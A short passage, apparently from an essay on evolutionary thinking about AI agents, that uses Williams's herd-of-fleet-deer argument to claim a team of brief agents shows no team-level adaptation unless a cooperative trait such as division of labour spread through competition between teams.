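Even then, Team 1 is only a team of brief agents, as Williams's herd was only a herd of fleet deer. Its members do not work together, so selection cannot have improved how they work together. To find an adaptation of the team itself, we would need to find a trait, such as a division of labour, that helps these agents when they work together, and check that it spread because teams with it outcompeted teams without it.
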